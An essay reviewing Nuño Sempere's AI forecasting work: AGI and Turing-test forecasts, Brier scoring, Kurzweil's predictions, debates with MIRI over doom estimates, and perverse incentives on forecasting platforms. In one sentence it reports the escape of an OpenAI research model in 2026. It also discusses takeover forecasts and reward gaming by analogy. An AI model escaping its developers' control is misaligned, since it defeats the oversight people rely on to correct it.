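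A longer test in Finnish came closer to Samotsvety's conditions. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. GPT-5.2 wrote its own instructions for passing as human. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 mistook the machine for the human, and three were too unsure to count. The judges did no better than guessing, so the model passed under the study's rules, though slightly fewer than half of them chose it.

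The judges' methods matter more than that narrow miss. Many judges relied on style, such as colloquial Finnish, and those judgments were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, but they did so in only 24 of 178 rounds. Skilled judges would presumably do this much more, and people in the top 5% with experts beside them would be harder to imitate than ordinary volunteers.

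Nobody has shown that the definition, taken literally, has been met. In October 2025, the crowd's estimate for a similar Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029. The definition could still have been met without a published pass, because Samotsvety asked when a system capable of passing would exist, whether or not anyone tested it. But the success of technical probing is a reason to doubt that GPT-5.2, at least, was such a system.

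Under a loose reading, the answer depends on the definition's "spirit". If that means the knowledge and reasoning a very able person could show in a text conversation, a yes is defensible by December 2026, since AI now solves open problems in mathematics. The case is weaker if it means the ability to do such a person's job. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in August, describes models that still struggle with complex, real-world tasks, and experiments in which AI managers try to run a real café and shop. Sempere mentioned in a 2023 essay that Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI, and someone reading one of them "in spirit" could easily end up applying another.

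Sempere's point about quirks has held up fairly well. Casual judges can no longer reliably identify the machines, and AI has become economically important even though informed judges still have some success.

### What the forecasts can score

The 31% forecast will receive a Brier score of (0.31 − 1)² = 0.48 if AGI arrives by 2030 and 0.31² = 0.10 if it does not. The highest of the eight forecasts, 40%, would score 0.36 or 0.16, and the lowest, 20%, would score 0.64 or 0.04. It is unclear whether an arrival during 2030 would count.

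The score already depends on which reading is used. The group's average date for a 10% chance of AGI was 2026. A 10% forecast for 2026 scores 0.81 if AGI has arrived under the loose reading and 0.01 if it has not. Someone who still trusts the January 2023 forecast, and thinks AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, should now give it about a 23% chance of arriving by 2030. That is the 21 percentage points between the forecasts for 2026 and 2030, divided by the 90% chance of no AGI by the end of 2026.

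The forecast of a million deaths has about eight years to run. AI has not killed anywhere near a million people in a year so far, but this is very weak evidence about whether 10% was right. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over ten years is about 2% over the first two, which leaves a 98% chance of no such disaster in that time. The chance would be 90% under the 40% forecast and 99.8% under the 1% forecast. If the danger grows as AI improves, the early years are even weaker evidence.

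Sempere made a similar point in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023). If a pandemic has a 2% chance of striking each year, people who always say 0% will have a slightly better record than people who say 2% until one strikes, which often takes decades. Even then, the 2% forecasters have only a slightly better Brier score, averaging 0.0196 over 49 quiet years and one pandemic, compared with 0.0200 for those who said 0%.

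The problem is worse for forecasts of AI takeover by 2100. The 25% aggregate will score 0.06 if no takeover happens and should score 0.56 if one does, but in the second case there may be no one left to calculate the score.

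## Sempere's criticisms of other AI forecasts

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published many predictions about life in 2009 and 2019. Sempere reviewed some of Kurzweil's work in *Accuracy of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for the 2010s*, and in 2020 he was one of 34 volunteers who checked the predictions for 2019. He has also criticised very high estimates of AI risk, the platforms that collect forecasts, and the use of forecasting to understand AI.

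### Kurzweil's predictions

The organiser split the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and sent them to the volunteers in random order. The instructions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, were to mark each statement on a five-point scale from true to false, judging only whether it was true in 2019, however specific or trivial it was. Twenty-four of the 34 volunteers completed the list.

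Overall, the volunteers rated 12% of the statements true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 50% false, and could not decide about the remaining 10% or so. Kurzweil's most accurate prediction was that society would still have an underclass. He did worst on virtual reality, where the volunteers unanimously rejected his predictions that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that a convincing simulated sense of touch would be widely available.

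Before the results came out, Sempere said he expected Kurzweil's predictions to be 30% to 40% accurate, based on his own investigations. The actual figure was 24%, counting predictions rated true or weakly true, or 27% if undecided cases are excluded.

Kurzweil had done better in an earlier check of his predictions for 2009, though *Assessing Kurzweil* concluded that he could not claim an accuracy above 50%. By one of his own counts, Kurzweil got 127 out of 147 predictions right, or 86%. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions*, a review of many forecasters' records, put his accuracy at 7%. These figures differ partly because they cover different sets of predictions, but also because the results depend heavily on who grades them.

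None of the percentages measures skill very well. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so he has no Brier score, and "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success under the 2019 instructions. The percentages also depend on timing. Kurzweil seems to have been wrong that most teaching and most meetings would be remote in 2019, but the pandemic made both true a year later.

Kurzweil's record of predicting gadgets may also be weak evidence of how accurate his AI forecasts are. He has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The Metaculus crowd also expected a computer to pass a demanding version of the test that year.

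### The case against very high doom estimates

In January 2023, Sempere (2023) explained in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* why he was uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He took the risk seriously and put it at about 10%, but he thought a chance of 70% or more within our lifetimes was "probably just incorrect". He had recently met someone who put the risk at 96% and was badly calibrated on other questions.

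Sempere admitted that he was partly arguing against his own earlier views. The essay was largely a reaction to ideas he had picked up from 2016 to 2019 among the rationalists, a community interested in clear thinking and AI risk, and perhaps nobody still held those ideas in that form.

His first worry was that arguments for doom depend on many steps. AI must become powerful, cause a catastrophe and then kill everyone. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 33%. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI multiplies the probabilities of its steps in this way, and the method tends to give lower estimates. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, had argued that the method is biased and that disaster could happen in many ways.

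Sempere wanted to give some weight both to the view that the method might be biased and to the view that doom might really require several things to go wrong. A member of MIRI's communications staff replied in the comments that Soares's arguments against the opposing view were good, though "debunked" was too strong a word, and that Soares had given reasons for expecting many routes to disaster instead of just asserting it. Sempere reread Soares's post and found mostly a list of things that would have to go right, with little argument for each. One item was that governments must not flail around, for which Soares cited the US response to COVID. Sempere thought the defence department would probably handle an AI threat, and that it was much more competent.

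Sempere also distrusted the concepts in these arguments. He compared them with the case for taxing land. In theory, such a tax is efficient because nobody can make more or less land in response to it, but a government has to measure what the land is worth without its buildings, which can introduce inefficiency. Similarly, much early thinking about AI risk imagined either a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power or a much stronger version of Eurisko, an old program that rewrote its own rules. Sempere was unsure how many of the resulting fears, such as alien values and skilful deception, applied to systems built with deep learning.

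Sempere suggested that forecasters ask how likely their argument is to be sound, and what they would believe if it were not. Suppose someone's argument makes doom certain, they are 70% sure it holds, and they would otherwise give doom 10%. Their overall estimate should be 73% (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1). To reach 96%, they would have to be about 96% sure of the argument. The overall estimate depends heavily on the fallback figure. If that were 50% instead of 10%, the original 73% estimate would be 85%.

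The MIRI staff member thought deep learning made matters worse, because its systems are opaque and their makers have few ways to control what happens inside them. Sempere answered that the language model GPT-3 seemed far safer than an old-fashioned self-improving AI of the same ability would have been. The staff member replied that GPT-3 was not AGI, so its good behaviour proved little. That reply looks stronger now, since the escape of an OpenAI research model in 2026 was much closer to the old fears than anything GPT-3 did.

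Another of Sempere's doubts has held up better. He thought AI might meet some definition of AGI and people might still be able to adapt, as they did to electricity and the internet. The MIRI staff member would have been very surprised by an AI that matched human physicists or heart surgeons without also outperforming people in other sciences. So far AI has become strong in mathematics but still struggles with many ordinary jobs. This supports Sempere's view that a single threshold is a poor guide to what happens next, though it does not show that people could adapt to AI that was better than them at everything.

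### Who looks for the arguments?

The most discussed part of the essay was about selection. People who find the case for AI risk convincing may make a career of it, but those who find it absurd usually do something else, so few people spend years building a case against it. Members of Samotsvety compared this with Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders have an answer to every common objection and hardly anyone works full-time on the other side. They added that this imbalance doesn't make a view wrong, since defenders of evolution have had similar resources against creationists.

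The MIRI staff member replied that people had argued about AI risk for decades, so a reader was unlikely to be missing anything huge. They said that each additional argument matters less and that anyone can judge the existing ones on their merits. They added that incentives in machine learning favor arguments against AI risk. They said machine learning researchers far outnumber the people who worry about extinction, have money and status at stake, and might find even a 10% chance of doom crazy.

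Sempere pointed out that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to argue against MIRI. A MIRI staff member cited a list he or she had published of reasons to worry less as evidence that MIRI did not hide the other side. Another commenter thought one list counted for little against everything else MIRI had written. Sempere said that he was not accusing anyone of hiding evidence, and that medieval scholars had produced many proofs of God without any conspiracy.

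The staff member also warned Sempere against reasoning that would let him dismiss doomers whatever they argued. If they gave mostly arguments for doom, he could say they were filtering the evidence, and if they gave as many against it, he could say they didn't really believe in doom. Sempere answered that strong evidence, such as experiments or mathematical proof, would still shift his view, but that fuzzy arguments would shift it much less.

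Sempere's arguments are stronger as objections to a 96% estimate than as support for his own 10%. The selection argument also counts against sceptics. An engineer who discusses AI risk only with other engineers hears a filtered set of arguments too, and companies that sell AI have an incentive to publicise the reassuring ones. Filtered arguments deserve less weight, whichever side they support. Discounting them moves a forecaster back towards their earlier belief, and Sempere gave little reason to think that this should be low. He wrote that unknown factors should pull very high estimates towards 50%. Applied evenly, that rule would also raise his own 10%, although he thought that most surprises would delay AI.

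Someone who worked at 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, said they found the arguments for high risk persuasive but had already lowered their estimate to near 5% for reasons like Sempere's. If they lowered it again after reading him, they would count the same doubts twice. They also noted that discounting estimates in this way gives alarmed experts a reason to exaggerate. Another commenter suspected that people often say 5% when they just mean they can't rule it out, and asked why so few say 0.1%.

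Sempere's argument about social pressure was the most personal part of the essay. He had been involved in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organised until 2019. He thought that taking people out of their normal lives made them more receptive to strange ideas, true or not. He quoted a CFAR co-founder, who had since left, as saying that its workshops had partly aimed to make people afraid of AI. The MIRI staff member had been to two of the workshops and found neither dishonest. Sempere himself did not expect other people to draw much from his experience at ESPR. At most, that experience is a reason to be less impressed by widespread agreement within one community.

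### Why AI is hard to forecast

In November 2023, Sempere wrote about the weaknesses of forecasting in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay written with early input from Misha Yagudin.

Forecasters learn from questions that resolve quickly, and some of what they learn may mislead them over longer periods. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasting next month but could be terrible for forecasting the next 20 years. Sempere also thought that technology had been fairly stagnant in recent decades, so forecasters might have adapted to conditions that were about to end.

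Good short-range forecasters disagree about AI. Sempere noted that Samotsvety was relatively bullish about how much AI would change the world, while forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were more bearish. He described the tournament's results as mixed. Choosing forecasters with good track records therefore doesn't settle how much AI will change the world, because the answer depends on which of them one picks.

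Events have favoured forecasters who expected fast AI progress. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI only a few per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts gave a somewhat higher figure. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This fits Sempere's warning about slow change, although it is a single question and does not directly test forecasts of extinction.

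There is little evidence about long-range forecasting in general. In his 2015 book *Superforecasting*, which Sempere quoted, Philip Tetlock wrote that experts' accuracy in his earlier research fell towards chance about five years out. But a 2023 paper on slow-moving political trends found that experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07 over 25 years, which Sempere thought "isn't terrible". That score may not show much skill, because if something happens in about 8% of cases, a forecaster who always says 8% will score about 0.07 without knowing anything about the individual cases. Predicting little change works well on slow-moving trends, but AI may not be one.

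#### Vague terms and late answers

Forecasting needs exact questions, which are hard to write about AI. Even computing power per dollar is hard to define. If an AI company raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and then pays them $1 billion for chips and a data centre, it is unclear what the computing power really cost. Automation is just as hard to define, because a business may redesign its product instead of replacing its workers one for one. Sempere gave the example of portable music players, which offered people something else rather than automating concert halls.

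He also warned that "leading lab" was hard to define. He defined one as a lab that had, within the last two years, done a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest at the time. Two years later, his team at Sentinel had this problem with its forecast about whether Meta had the most capable AI.

Precise questions can still be dull or useless. The Metaculus tournament on AI progress opened with questions about the number of language-processing papers, the share of US GDP from software and information services, and the price of graphics chips. Sempere complained that he could not see which decisions the answers would affect. He would rather have asked whether a particular line of safety research would succeed, or whether a funder would renew its grants to a safety organisation, though he accepted that such questions might be harder to write well.

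The first two of those Metaculus questions run until 2030, so nobody can score them yet, but they will resolve in time to be useful. A question about whether AI will permanently disempower humanity resolves yes only when it is too late for anyone to act. Asking whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth has a similar flaw, because a forecaster who correctly predicts it gains almost nothing from the prize and so has an incentive to say no. A high forecast of disaster may also frighten people into preventing it, which makes the forecast look wrong.

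Short-range bets could get around some of these problems if people who disagree about the long run also disagreed about next year, but often they do not. Sempere was disappointed that a series of debates between MIRI and its critics in late 2021 had not produced a string of $100,000 bets, and he concluded that some views about AI make no distinctive prediction until everyone dies.

#### The missing hypothesis

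Updating on evidence only shifts a forecaster's belief among possibilities they have thought of, and Sempere suspected that in AI these often don't include the true one. His main example was MIRI, which had worried about AI for many years but failed to foresee the rise of large language models or prepare for them. The MIRI staff member who answered his earlier essay had similarly admitted that the institute's leading scenario around 2010 was not that people would tweak an old approach and add much more computing power.

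This criticism is fair, but most people would have failed the same test, and Sempere applied the criticism to observers in general. He did not think it was a reason to give up on probabilities. He thought scenario planning, for example, could be even worse, because it may assume more firmly that the planner knows how events could unfold and may give no warning when every scenario is wrong.

### What the platforms reward

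Two years earlier, Sempere wrote a paper with Alex Lawsen about forecasters' motives. They divided the problems into two types. In the first, a platform's score rewards the wrong thing, as with the faulty treatment of time on Good Judgment Open and Foretell. In the second, forecasters have a goal, such as winning a prize, that differs from the goals of the people who run the platform.

Metaculus tournaments paid money to the top few finishers, which gives people a reason to distort their forecasts. For example, ten people might compete for one prize on a single question, all knowing that the event has an 80% chance of happening. If everyone says 80%, they tie and each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If one person says 100% instead, they will win outright 80% of the time, even though their expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20.

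The others can work this out too. Once all ten say 100%, each again has a one-in-ten chance of winning. Switching to 0% doubles the chance of winning outright to 20%, despite a very poor expected score of 0.80. Having many questions in a tournament weakens this incentive but does not remove it. Prizes also discourage people from sharing information, because it may help a rival reach the top places.

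Sempere and Lawsen saw a partial similarity to AI alignment. In both cases, rewarding a measurable score may produce behaviour that raises the score without serving its purpose.

The problem is now also relevant to tests of how well language models forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites Sempere and Lawsen's paper. A developer who wants to top a leaderboard has much the same motive as a person who wants to win a forecasting prize. If many of the questions depend on one event, such as an election, a model that gives one result a very high probability may beat a better-calibrated model, and with enough models entered, the winner may just be the most overconfident one that guessed right. Average scores over many unrelated questions are more reliable evidence than rankings.

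In the later essay, Sempere suggested that platforms could address the lack of sharing by putting forecasters into teams, as INFER did with Samotsvety, or by using scoring rules that pay people for improving one another's forecasts, though such rules cost more. He also attributed shallow work to low pay. Most forecasters are hobbyists who spend little time on each question, and the good ones tend to leave as their ordinary careers advance.

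### What Sempere would do instead

Despite these criticisms, Sempere thought forecasting did "OK" compared with other ways of trying to understand AI, such as books, think-tank reports, online arguments and deference to famous thinkers. He made an exception for a brilliant theorist who really understands the subject, and suggested the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler "on a good day" as an example.

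Sempere offered a wealthy funder three options. The cheapest was to ask forecasters many short-range and long-range questions about AI, then give more weight to the long-range answers of those who did well on the short-range questions. He called this a Faustian bargain, since skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Still, it has an advantage over relying on a general record in geopolitics, because it tests people on AI itself. The Olympiad question, for example, would have counted against people who expected slow progress in AI, even if they were good at forecasting elections and wars.

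Another option was to write out competing hypotheses about AI, track the evidence for each, and turn pundits' claims into probabilities so that pundits lose influence when they are wrong. Sempere hoped this might let people anticipate developments six months to two years sooner. The most ambitious option was to build a new kind of forecasting around specific decisions, with better data. For example, he wanted surveys of AI researchers to run on a fixed schedule, with forecasting questions about the results written five years in advance.

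In December 2023 he followed the essay with *Long list of AI questions*. Better questions make it easier to compare forecasters, but they cannot cover possibilities that nobody has thought of. Sempere's sceptical essay partly addressed this problem by favouring protections, such as bunkers, that would help against many dangers, including unknown ones. His 2026 call for the forecasting community to turn towards AI resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, fits the same preference. Such resilience is useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2040.
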